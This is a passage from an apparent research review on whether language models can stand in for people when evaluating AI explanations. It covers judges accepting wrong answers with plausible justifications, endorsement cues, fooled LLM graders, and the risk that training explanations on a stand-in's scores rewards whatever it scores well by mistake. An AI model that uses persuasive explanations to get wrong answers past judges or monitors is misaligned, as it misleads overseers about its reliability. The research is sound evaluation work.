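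When people were tested in the same way as student models, the uninformative maps helped them about as little as they helped the models, with no clear benefit in any of the three tasks. So the student model's apparent immunity to empty explanations is due at least as much to the design of the test as to the student being a model.

Simulation accuracy can also miss things that people have learned. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 people tried to predict whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. During training, they could edit the reviews and watch the verdict change. No explanation significantly improved their predictions. But some people had also seen lists of words that tend to push the verdict one way or the other. In test rounds without explanations, they reversed 31.6 per cent of the verdicts by editing the reviews, compared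 with 12.4 per cent for people who had trained without explanations. The word lists came from a simple student model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate the classifier.

### Training explanations to raise the score

Once researchers can score explanations automatically, they can train a system to produce ones that score well. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) did this in *Learning to Scaffold*. A transformer calculates attention in many separate parts, called heads, which give weight to different words. Their explainer learns how much each head should count towards the highlights. The student takes a training step using the current highlights. The program then calculates how a small change to the head weights would affect how well the student matches the teacher on reviews without highlights. It adjusts the weights to improve the match and repeats the process, leaving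 the teacher unchanged.

With 500 film reviews, students matched the teacher 81.7 per cent of the time without explanations, 83.0 per cent with a plain average of all the heads, and 91.5 per cent with the learned highlights. The gains were smaller for images, where accuracy rose from 81.2 to 83.1 per cent with 2,250 training examples.

Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether the learned explanations looked sensible to people. On film reviews, the learned highlights matched passages people had marked better than the plain average did. Three volunteers ranked the learned heat maps closest to how they would explain the images themselves. These checks measured how plausible the explanations looked, but not how much people relied on them. Because an explanation that looks right may also make a wrong answer easier to accept, the results don't show whether this kind of training increases or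 reduces overreliance.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a later system that rewards explanations partly for raising the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading them.

### When the recipient changes

An explanation method's score depends on which student model learns from it. Pruthi and colleagues compared the rankings of explanation methods that they got with different students, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.52 across all pairs of students and training methods, but only 0.28 between BERT-large and the BiLSTM when both used multitask learning. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of student.

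The problem also arises with models that read the explanation at test time. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models that had to predict that behaviour. Because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, they helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two arrangements. They had language models answer questions about short passages and explain their answers. In one test, a judge model (GPT-5-mini) read an explanation and predicted how the model that wrote it would answer another question about the passage. In the other, they trained a smaller student model on the original model's answers, with or without its explanations, and tested the student on new questions without explanations.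 The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of answers predicted exactly, in percentage points.

| | Judge, Llama's answers | Student, Llama's answers | Judge, Mistral's answers | Student, Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |
| **Reasons given after the answer** | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| **Most important sentence** | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
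| **Most important word** | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped both the judge and the student. Explanations that used a fixed template to quote the most important sentence from the passage helped the judge a great deal but did not help the student. Hong and Roth also report that the judge's and student's scores correlated most strongly for step-by-step reasoning, and weakly or negatively for the template explanations. But each correlation was calculated from only six pairs of numbers, from three models and two closely related measures, so the gains themselves are better evidence.

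Hong and Roth explain the difference by saying that the judge can use an explanation immediately, whereas the student has to learn something general from it. A simpler reason may be that the student sees the passage and the judge doesn't. They write that the judge sees it too, but the judge prompts they print contain only the questions, the model's first answer and, in one condition, the explanation. If so, a sentence quoted from the passage would give the judge new information but give the student none. Two other results fit this reading. Even a sentence chosen at random from the passage improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 4.5 points. Llama's step-by-step reasoning also improved the judge's predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so much of the information in it was about the passage and not about Llama.

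## Whether language models also defer to explanations

Unlike a student model, a model stand-in reads the explanation while it decides, so it can defer to it. The premise that such a model doesn't respond to explanations as people do could mean three things: that models feel no trust, that they don't respond to empty explanations, or that explanations don't mislead them. Any of these could be true without the others. A model that feels no trust might still accept more wrong answers when they come with reasons, and a model that ignores filler might still be misled by a well-made argument.

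### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

Cai and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether explanations mislead models. Their benchmark, JUPE, keeps the image, the question and the proposed answer fixed and varies only the explanation. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered the questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong, and wrote the explanations. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 mini itself, then judged each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The judges saw the image but had no answer key. Either "incorrect" rating counted as a rejection.

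Two kinds of explanation gave plausible support for the answer. One was a plain justification written after the fact. In one example, for a chart of income per person, the justification was that Pakistan's line finished lowest at the right-hand edge with Ethiopia's just above it, so Ethiopia was second from the bottom. The other kind was the step-by-step reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with its answer. The two controls were an empty explanation that would fit almost any picture and a mismatched one borrowed from a different question of the same type. The table gives averages over the 14 judges, with changes in discriminability (d′) and the decision criterion (c) relative to no explanation.

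| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 76.7% | 42.4% | – | – |
| **Plain justification** | 87.4% | 29.7% | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 88.3% | 28.6% | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| **Empty explanation** | 74.9% | 45.5% | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| **Mismatched explanation** | 46.0% | 74.5% | +0.05 | +0.95 |

Plain justifications made the judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. The criterion fell (95 per cent interval −0.50 to −0.29), but the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by discriminability, did not clearly change (−0.16 to +0.26). A trust cue produces the same pattern in people. In the experiments where people read explanations written by language models, the criterion fell by about 0.1 to 0.2. The tasks are too different to conclude that models defer more than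 people in general, but these models responded at least as strongly as the people did.

Almost none of this shows up in overall accuracy. With plain justifications, the average judge accepted about nine more of the 84 right answers and about twelve more of the 96 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3 per cent. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate with plausible explanations, although the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. The damage is clearer if a developer uses the judges to estimate how often GPT-5.4 mini is right. The true figure is 47 per cent, but the judges would have put it at about 67 per cent from the answers alone and at 78 per cent with plain justifications attached.

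Explanations also overturned verdicts that had seemed firm. When given a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, since the judges also reversed themselves in 10 per cent of these cases when the added text was empty.

Explanations written to persuade had no more effect than plain ones on the main set, but they also lowered rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent on 70 easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93 per cent of the time by themselves. The judges had little reason to defer on questions they could usually answer, so their deference wasn't just a sensible response to ignorance.

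The effect doesn't depend on one writer's style either. When Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the plain justifications, rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.4 points, compared with 12.7 with the original versions. The effect also remained when the researchers asked the judges to reason before giving a verdict.

In another test, with 12 judges and photographs of everyday scenes, the researchers added a red box around the object named in the proposed answer. Judges rejected 73.0 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5 per cent with a plain justification, and 50.3 per cent with both the justification and the box. The box correctly showed where the object was, but gave no evidence that the object was the right answer.

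### Empty and mismatched explanations

The empty explanation was a fixed paragraph about careful examination and spatial arrangement, which included the claim that "several key visual elements stand out". It moved the judges slightly towards rejection (95 per cent interval for the change in the criterion c, +0.03 to +0.12). If the presence of an explanation were enough to increase acceptance, c should have fallen. In this test, then, plausible and relevant content made models more likely to accept, but text that only looked like an explanation did not.

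The judges varied around this average, with ten moving towards rejection and four towards acceptance. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, rejected 41.7 per cent of wrong answers with no explanation and 32.3 per cent with the empty one. The difference is nine answers out of 96, so it may be noise, but it would be wrong to say that no model responded to empty text.

The empty paragraph is also a poor match for the placebic explanations that psychologists give to people. "Because I have to make copies" supports the request, if only weakly. The JUPE paragraph never mentions the proposed answer, and it ends by saying that a conclusion can be drawn "with moderate confidence", which might make a judge less likely to accept the answer. Four human raters scored a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they read as reasoning for the answer. The empty ones averaged 1.96 and the plausible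 ones about 4.5. A closer equivalent would be something like "The answer is Ethiopia because that is what the chart shows", which endorses the answer without giving evidence. Cai and colleagues didn't test this kind of explanation. Their plain justifications both endorsed the answer and described the image, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from endorsement alone.

Some evidence suggests that endorsement alone can change a model's answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to three small reasoning models and added a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". The models became more likely to choose the suggested option. A professor's suggestion had the largest effect, and a friend's had nearly the same effect as a dog's. In two of the models, the effect persisted when the prompt described the source as no better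 than chance, and even when it described the source as never right, which should have made the suggested option less attractive. None of the suggestions came with a reason, so the models were responding to advice alone. In JUPE, the judge sees a proposed answer in every condition, so any such effect is already present before the explanation is added.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that models that grade answers against a reference solution can reward wrong answers because of superficial patterns in the response. The claim that models don't respond to empty explanations therefore can't be extended to empty cues in general. Its support comes from one well-controlled test of one kind of empty text.

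The mismatched explanations had a much larger effect than the empty ones. One described a rise in Tajikistan's share of disease burden between 2000 and 2009, and the judge saw it beside an unrelated question. All 14 judges became more inclined to reject answers, and acceptance of right answers fell from 76.7 to 46.0 per cent. The judges evidently detected the mismatch and counted it against the answer, even though their instructions were to judge whether the answer was correct based on the image.

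These judges had been far too lenient to begin with, and the mismatched explanations led them to use a stricter criterion. This gave the best accuracy of any condition in the table, about 61 per cent, although discriminability hardly changed.

### Two models that resisted

Two of the 14 judges rejected wrong answers more often when the answers came with plausible explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7 per cent with a plain justification. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate rose from 28.1 to 38.5 per cent.

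They seem to have done so for different reasons. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its criterion rose by 0.12 with plain justifications and by 0.11 with empty ones, and mismatched explanations moved it less than they moved any other judge. Luna's criterion hardly changed, but its discriminability rose by 0.50 with plain justifications, which suggests that it used them as information. At least part of that gain must have another cause or be noise, because its discriminability also rose by 0.29 with the empty paragraph, which contains no information about the image.

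Luna's resistance to explanations didn't fully carry over to the photographs of everyday scenes, where Cai and colleagues report a small effect. When wrong answers came with plain justifications, the rates at which Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Luna rejected them each fell by at most 4.2 points, compared with an average of 20.3 points for the open models.

Ability doesn't explain which two judges resisted, although the open models, which were mostly less accurate on the questions themselves, did give way more on the main set. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly by itself (73.9 per cent), but its rejection of wrong answers still fell from 40.6 to 33.0 per cent. Luna resisted despite answering only 47.2 per cent correctly. The difference may instead come from the amount of reasoning. The researchers set each commercial model to the lowest level it offered, which was "low" for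 Gemini 3.1 Pro but "minimal" or "none" for the others, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have resisted because it reasoned for longer. JUPE doesn't show how any of these models would behave with full reasoning.

### Long reasoning and stronger judges

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares weaker and stronger judges using text alone. In the main experiment, the model Qwen3-8B answered factual and mathematical questions, and ten models judged the answers with and without its reasoning. When asked who the girl is in a Green Day music video, for example, Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman, and its reasoning described her as a fan with a connection to the band. Tu and colleagues cite this as an example of reasoning that misleads weak judges because each step fits the one before, even though the starting point is false.

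The researchers conclude that the presence and fluency of reasoning easily sway weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence. The table gives their results, recalculated for 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered 116 correctly. Qwen3-8B is also one of the four judges in the table. The researchers class it as weak and the other three as strong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in d′ | Change in c |
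|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| **GPT-4o** | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | −0.3 | +1.0 |

The reasoning misled the weak judge, which accepted six in seven of the wrong answers after seeing it. The three strong judges became more reluctant to accept any answer, which helps accuracy when 77 per cent of the answers are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 84.0 per cent, but the table gives no sign that any of the three got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On another set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 again accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 78.6 to 76.8 per cent. The strong judges seem more likely to have been suspicious of Qwen3-8B's reasoning in general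 than skilled at finding its errors.

The strong judges' suspicion also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning, every judge, strong or weak, accepted more answers when shown the reasoning, including more wrong ones. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks well structured even when the answer is wrong. A strong judge that resists clumsy explanations may therefore still be misled by a good one.

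To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning and left the answers unchanged. With the statements at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91 to 61 per cent and GPT-4o's from 49 to 18 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24 to 1 per cent, although about 45 per cent of the answers in this experiment were correct. Acceptance usually fell less when the statements were at the end. Like the mismatched explanations in JUPE, these insertions made judges reject good answers because something was wrong with the text around them.

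Tu and colleagues call this an effect of fluency, but the inserted sentences were fluent and instead disrupted relevance and coherence. The experiment also didn't test empty reasoning, so it can't establish that weak judges respond to the presence of reasoning apart from its content, and the JUPE control suggests that most wouldn't. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which further limits the experiment.

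### People and models rating the same answers

Unlike these two studies, *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) had people judge its material in the same way as the models. It used 100 common-sense questions, each with the correct answer and one wrong one, and GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms.

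The researchers collected 3,000 ratings from people who had read an argument for, an argument against, or both, and took the ratings without arguments from an earlier study. Seventeen models gave 13,600 ratings of the same items. The scale ran from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how much each argument changed the average rating, with the two sets of questions combined.

| | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
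|---|---|---|---|
| **Argument for a correct answer** | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| **Argument for a wrong answer** | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| **Argument against a correct answer** | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| **Argument against a wrong answer** | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |

In three of the four rows, people and models moved in the same direction. When the argument supported a wrong answer, the case most relevant to overreliance, models moved about twice as far as people. An argument's length had almost no relation to the size of its effect on either group, which is further evidence that longer explanations don't persuade simply by being long.

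The exception is the first row, where an argument for a correct answer made people less sure of it. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious invites doubt, because people don't normally argue for what everyone accepts. The wording may have contributed to this, since the arguments defended each answer as "plausible", which was also the label for 3, the middle of the scale. People's ratings moved towards 3 for both correct and wrong answers, while the models' ratings of correct answers moved away from it.

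Despite this difference, supporting arguments narrowed the gap between the average ratings of correct and wrong answers for both people and models. The gap shrank from 1.85 to 1.04 points for people, from 1.90 to 1.20 for OpenAI's models, and from 1.16 to 0.66 for the other models. After reading arguments for and against together, people barely changed their ratings of wrong answers, but the models still rated them 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than before.

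Palta and colleagues measured plausibility, not whether anyone would act on an answer, and their models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, their results, together with JUPE and the experiments on reasoning, are enough to show that explanations can mislead models. Most of the models in these studies accepted wrong answers more readily, or rated them higher, after reading a plausible case for them.

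### Feelings and behaviour

Models can make decisions that look trusting, but neither these decisions nor the evidence above shows whether models feel trust. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that models, like people, would approve larger loans or more hours of babysitting for someone whose description suggested competence and integrity. The researchers call this "emulated trust" and warn that it may come from consistently mapping descriptions to judgements rather than forming beliefs about others as people do. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) attributes most of the conformity that models show in peer-pressure tests to something other than a speaker. Its controls included putting the wrong answer in a web page or a corrupted log file, where any deference can be explained without social influence.

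Researchers can study whether a model relies on a partner without settling whether the model feels anything. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) defines trust entirely by what a model does with an imperfect partner, such as relying on its work, paying to check it, or helping it improve. In 324 simulated collaborations, each with three decisions in a row, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at every step 97 per cent of the time. Six other models did so 56 to 82 per cent of the time, and many of their mistakes were paying for checks that weren't worth the cost.

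The same applies to a model that stands in for people, which only has to accept and reject the answers they would. It would do this well if the same explanations led it into the same mistakes, whether or not it felt trust.

Language models' decisions can differ a good deal from people's. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. One argued that people in Nepal should stick to their traditional fear of snakes because it had long saved lives. On a five-point scale, people rated the fallacious comments 2.40 with no information about the author, 2.53 when they were labeled as written by an AI, and 3.35 when they were labeled as written by a human. The labels made no significant difference to the ratings of sound comments. Three language models rated the same comments under the same labels,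 and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. A researcher who used those models in place of people would have concluded that the labels were harmless.

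## Whether model stand-ins rank explanations as people do

A designer choosing between two explanations only needs to know which would serve people better. A model stand-in could therefore be useful even if it made far more correct decisions than people do, as long as it ranked the explanations in the same order. Matching people's ranking is a much easier test than matching their scores.

### When the order survives

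Suppose people's average score with explanation k is h_k, and the stand-in's score is m_k. The difference between them is the stand-in's error, b_k:

m_k = h_k + b_k

Subtracting the equation for one explanation from the equation for the other gives:

m_1 − m_2 = (h_1 − h_2) + (b_1 − b_2)

If the stand-in scores 20 points too high with both explanations, the errors cancel and the order is right. The stand-in can get the order wrong only if its errors differ, and only if that difference favours the worse explanation by enough to wipe out the better one's lead. It therefore keeps the order whenever:

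|b_1 − b_2| < |h_1 − h_2|

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because unequal errors that favour the better explanation merely exaggerate its lead.

A trust cue that works on people but not on the stand-in makes the errors unequal. In the invented example below, people and a stand-in judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers, once with plain explanations and once with polished ones. The polished explanations contain slightly more information, but their confident style also makes people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

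| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People, plain** | 88 | 50 | 69% |
| **People, polished** | 94 | 60 | 67% |
| **People, polished, if style had no effect** | 89 | 47 | 71% |
| **Stand-in, plain** | 90 | 30 | 80% |
| **Stand-in, polished** | 91 | 27 | 82% |

The stand-in overestimates people's scores by 11 points with the plain explanation and by 15 with the polished one. This four-point difference in error is larger than the two-point difference in people's scores, so the stand-in ranks the polished explanation higher, although people do worse with it. If the style had had no effect on people, they would have scored 71 per cent with the polished explanation, the error would have been 11 points for both, and the stand-in would have ranked the two correctly.

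A stand-in that lost the same four points to the polished style would also rank the explanations correctly. This is possible because plausible explanations sway most of the models that researchers have tested, but the effect has to be about as large as it is in people. If a stand-in is swayed much more easily than people are, it could reject an explanation that would have helped them.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give the same sufficient condition. They compare stand-ins to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar enough. Their working assumptions are that the model has learned something about how people respond in the task and that the explanations are of clearly different types.

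The second assumption should help by widening the gap between people's scores, but it could also make the errors more unequal. A paragraph of fluent reasons and a heat map differ in how persuasive they are as well as in what they tell people. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that they derived their condition algebraically, which doesn't guarantee that real models satisfy it. Checking it for a new pair of explanations requires people's scores, which the stand-in was supposed to save the researcher from collecting.

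### Five human studies and 14 models

Kenny and colleagues adapted five published human studies for 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma and Qwen. For four of the studies, they correlated the order of the models' average scores with the order of people's, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. For the fifth, on loan applications, they checked whether models, like people, were less willing to carry out more costly plans.

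| Study | Task | Average rank correlation | Wrong advice | Condition without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teaching** | Learn a rule from examples, then predict new cases | 0.71 | No | Yes |
| **Reliance** | Judge whether someone earns over $50,000 | 0.67 | Yes | Only without any AI advice |
| **Engagement** | Rate how likely you are to see a recommended film | 0.76 | No | Yes |
| **Model improvement** | Edit training data to improve a diabetes classifier | 0.57 | No | No |
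| **Loan applications** | Rate your willingness to carry out a plan for getting a loan | 0.51 | No | No |

Averaged over the five studies, the correlation between a model's rankings and people's was positive for every model, from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. This is evidence that models can predict something about people's rankings, but it is weaker than it looks, because three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three has a positive correlation half the time. The researchers also treated the human orders as certain, although some of the gaps were small. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6 per cent after seeing how each example would have to change to get a different outcome, 61.4 per cent after reading a cause for each outcome, and 59.0 per cent with no explanation. Eight of the 14 models reproduced that order exactly, but repeating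 the study with people might produce a different order.

The reliance study is the only one of the five in which the AI sometimes gave wrong advice; it was right in 62.5 per cent of cases. People did best when its predictions came with similar examples, next best with no AI, and worst when the predictions came with scores showing how much each feature mattered. Four models reproduced this order. Nine had a correlation of 0.5, which means they swapped two adjacent conditions out of the three. The condition with no AI was in the middle, so each of these nine models was wrong about whether one kind of explained advice was better or worse than no advice.

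Even a perfect match in this study would provide little evidence about trust cues. Nobody received the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of explaining the advice from the effect of giving it. Kenny and colleagues plot the models' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, but their rank correlations use overall accuracy.

The engagement study comes closest to measuring persuasion. People imagined having $7 and a free evening, and rated how likely they were to see a recommended film. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.93 with no explanation and ranged from 3.94 to 5.25 with one, so the worst explanation was less persuasive than none. The models reproduced this order fairly well, which suggests that they can partly predict which explanations make people more willing to follow a recommendation. But no recommendation was right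 or wrong, so the study can't show whether that willingness was misplaced.

Agreement was least reliable in the model-improvement study, where two Claude models had correlations of −0.5 and only five of the 14 models had 95 per cent intervals entirely above zero. Kenny and colleagues point out that the human differences were small and that the explanations overlapped, since one of the three conditions combined the other two. They also used a language model to review 420 of the attempts. It flagged 21 per cent for contradicting the numbers supplied and 16 per cent for misusing the results of earlier attempts, though neither kind of error was closely related to whether an attempt succeeded.

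The researchers ran a second reliance task, in which models inferred people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well without help that advice could improve their answers only a little, and the researchers left this task out of their main results. In the loan study, they dropped a second measure of a plan's cost after seeing the data, because it treated large and small changes alike.

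Kenny and colleagues also looked at 26 pairs of conditions and found that more models reproduced the human order when the human gap was larger (a correlation of 0.54), as the condition predicts. Running a stand-in more often only makes its own ranking more stable. With 100 responses or sets of responses, the models recovered on average 93 per cent of the pairwise orders they gave with their full data, but more runs won't correct a model that doesn't respond to a trust cue.

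### Earlier attempts

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a separate model, which they call an agent, for each kind of explanation. The agent receives the information a participant in a human study would see and learns to give the correct answer. Its accuracy on new cases shows how much useful information the explanation contains.

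One of their three tasks was to judge whether increasing a particular feature would raise a model's prediction. The researchers compared LIME with SHAP and GAM, two other ways of showing how much each feature contributes, and with no explanation, testing 20 people in each condition.

| | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|
| **LIME** | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| **SHAP** | 64.9% | 41.4% |
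| **GAM** | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| **No explanation** | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The agent scored far higher than people did, but LIME was the most useful explanation for both. The agent's ranking of the other three conditions was the exact reverse of people's, though the differences among those conditions were not significant for people. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. In the other two tasks, predicting a model's output and spotting faulty training data, large gaps between agents again matched large gaps between people.

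All three tasks included a condition without explanations, but none asked anyone to accept or reject advice that might be wrong. Even if one had, the agent would be poor at detecting trust cues. It is trained on correct answers, so it learns to ignore anything in an explanation that doesn't help predict them, including a persuasive tone. Chen and colleagues say they left people's cognitive biases out of the agent and intend it to help researchers plan human studies, not replace them.

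*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier human study to seven language models that had no special training. In that study, people tried to predict an app's verdicts about whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some explanations gave the cause of a verdict, and others described what would have changed it. The original researchers tested how the topic and the type of explanation affected ratings of helpfulness, accuracy and confidence, which gave nine statistical results.

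The best two models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the nine. The models did best on accuracy and worst on confidence, which is relevant to trust. The study had no condition without explanations and no advice to accept or reject, and Bombassei De Bona and colleagues say their approach can't replicate measurements of real trust.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) nevertheless cite this result in *ConSim* to support using language models in place of people to rank explanations based on high-level concepts. They ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, and found that different language models gave consistent rankings. But models can agree with one another and still all differ from people, and Poché and colleagues accept that such models don't replace human studies. Their tests include conditions without explanations, but the stand-in models' task is to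 predict another model's output, so they have no wrong advice to resist.

### Birds and follow-up questions

Stronger evidence comes from tuning explanations to a model and then giving them to people. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer to describe a bird in a few features, such as "yellow belly" or "black wing". A second model, the listener, saw the description but not the picture, and had to work out which species a classifier had named. Training rewarded descriptions that were true and helped the listener. With six features per bird and 200 possible species, the listener was right 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent when training rewarded only truth.

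Forty people then did the same task with five species. The tuned descriptions, which had helped a model, also improved people's overall accuracy. The improvement was largest with a version that mentioned only the head, colours and patterns, which the researchers expected people to find easier to use.

The results for individual species are less reassuring. In all three that Teneggi and colleagues discuss in detail, the model and people disagreed about which of the two tuned versions was better.

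| | Model, any features | Model, head, colours and patterns | People, any features | People, head, colours and patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American goldfinch** | 100% | 96% | 52% | 79% |
| **Wilson's warbler** | 83% | 96% | 60% | 36% |
| **Black and white warbler** | 100% | 87% | 71% | 94% |

The goldfinch shows how this can happen. The version that could use any features described the bird as yellow with a short bill, which also fits a Wilson's warbler. The other version mentioned its black wings and forehead. Each human figure comes from only about 32 responses, but the gaps between these figures are 23 to 27 points, too large to dismiss easily as chance. The researchers also chose species on which the model did well, so the study can't show whether people struggle with the species that the model finds difficult.

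The study shows that a model can help find informative explanations. It did not test whether those explanations would also make people accept a wrong identification, because participants saw no pictures and received no AI advice to accept or reject. It compared the tuned descriptions with random ones but did not include a condition without descriptions.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared people's performance with and without explanations. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

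The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations sometimes misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one person concluded that "police officers will be judged dangerous". Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. The rise in confidence may be another sign of this, but everyone saw the explanations second and may have felt surer simply because the task was familiar by then.

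When language models did the same task, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one. These gains are much larger than people's but aren't comparable, because people had to guess every time, whereas the models could abstain, which counted as a wrong answer. Much of the models' gain came from answering more often. On the questions about GPT-4 that the stronger judge did answer, explanations changed its accuracy by between −1.7 and +5.2 points, depending on the type of question and explanation, which is much closer to the human result.

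The weaker judge's individual predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, with or without explanations. Explanations of GPT-4's answers helped people most, by six points, when the follow-up question included extra background facts, but they helped both judges least on those questions. The six-point gain could be noise, since there were 100 human predictions per type of question.

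GPT-4's original answer was sometimes wrong, but the volunteers only had to predict its next answer, as a student model does. The study therefore can't measure overreliance.

### A validation that could detect a trust cue

None of these studies tested both people and model stand-ins on right and wrong advice, with and without an explanation. Palta and colleagues came closest when they compared how people and models rate common-sense answers, but they measured how plausible the answers seemed and included no empty arguments.

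A suitable test would use the design suggested earlier for placebic explanations, showing both stand-ins and people right and wrong answers with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, warns that a study may measure only a placebo effect if its explanations don't reflect how the model works. Including empty explanations would show how large that effect is.

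The researchers would then have to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw an AI's predictions with or without explanations. The explanations made people rely on the AI more but brought no clear gain in average accuracy, because reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as reliance on accurate ones. A stand-in that ignored the explanations would also have shown no gain in accuracy, so it would have appeared to agree with people in a comparison of average accuracy alone.

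A stand-in can also match people's overall reliance on the AI but differ in when it relies on it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that people went against the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and that the AI was right in about two-thirds of those. A stand-in could go against the AI equally often but mostly when it was wrong, and so judge its answers much better than the people it was meant to represent. Reporting reliance separately for right and wrong answers can also show that an explanation does more than increase agreement. Cohen and colleagues, for example, found that explanations of logic questions raised both agreement with right answers and recovery from wrong ones.

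In the invented example with the plain and polished explanations, reporting discriminability (d′) and decision criterion (c) separately would show where the stand-in fails. With the polished explanation, d′ rises slightly for both people (from about 1.2 to 1.3) and the stand-in (from about 1.8 to 2.0), so the stand-in correctly ranks the polished explanation as more informative. But people's c falls from about −0.6 to −0.9, while the stand-in's stays near −0.4. The researcher could keep using the stand-in to compare how informative explanations are and use people to measure how persuasive they are.

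Separate figures also greatly reduce the number of human decisions the test needs. A researcher would need about 8,500 human decisions per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 69 and 67 per cent correct decisions, assuming that the decisions are independent. Detecting the rise in wrong answers accepted would take nearly 400 decisions on wrong answers per condition, as noted earlier.

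## What happens when explanations are trained on a stand-in's decisions

Training on a stand-in's decisions is riskier than using it to rank a few finished explanations. When it ranks a few, it has only a few chances to get the order wrong. A system in training writes thousands of explanations and learns to produce whatever scores well, including anything the stand-in scores highly by mistake.

### Turning a decision into a reward

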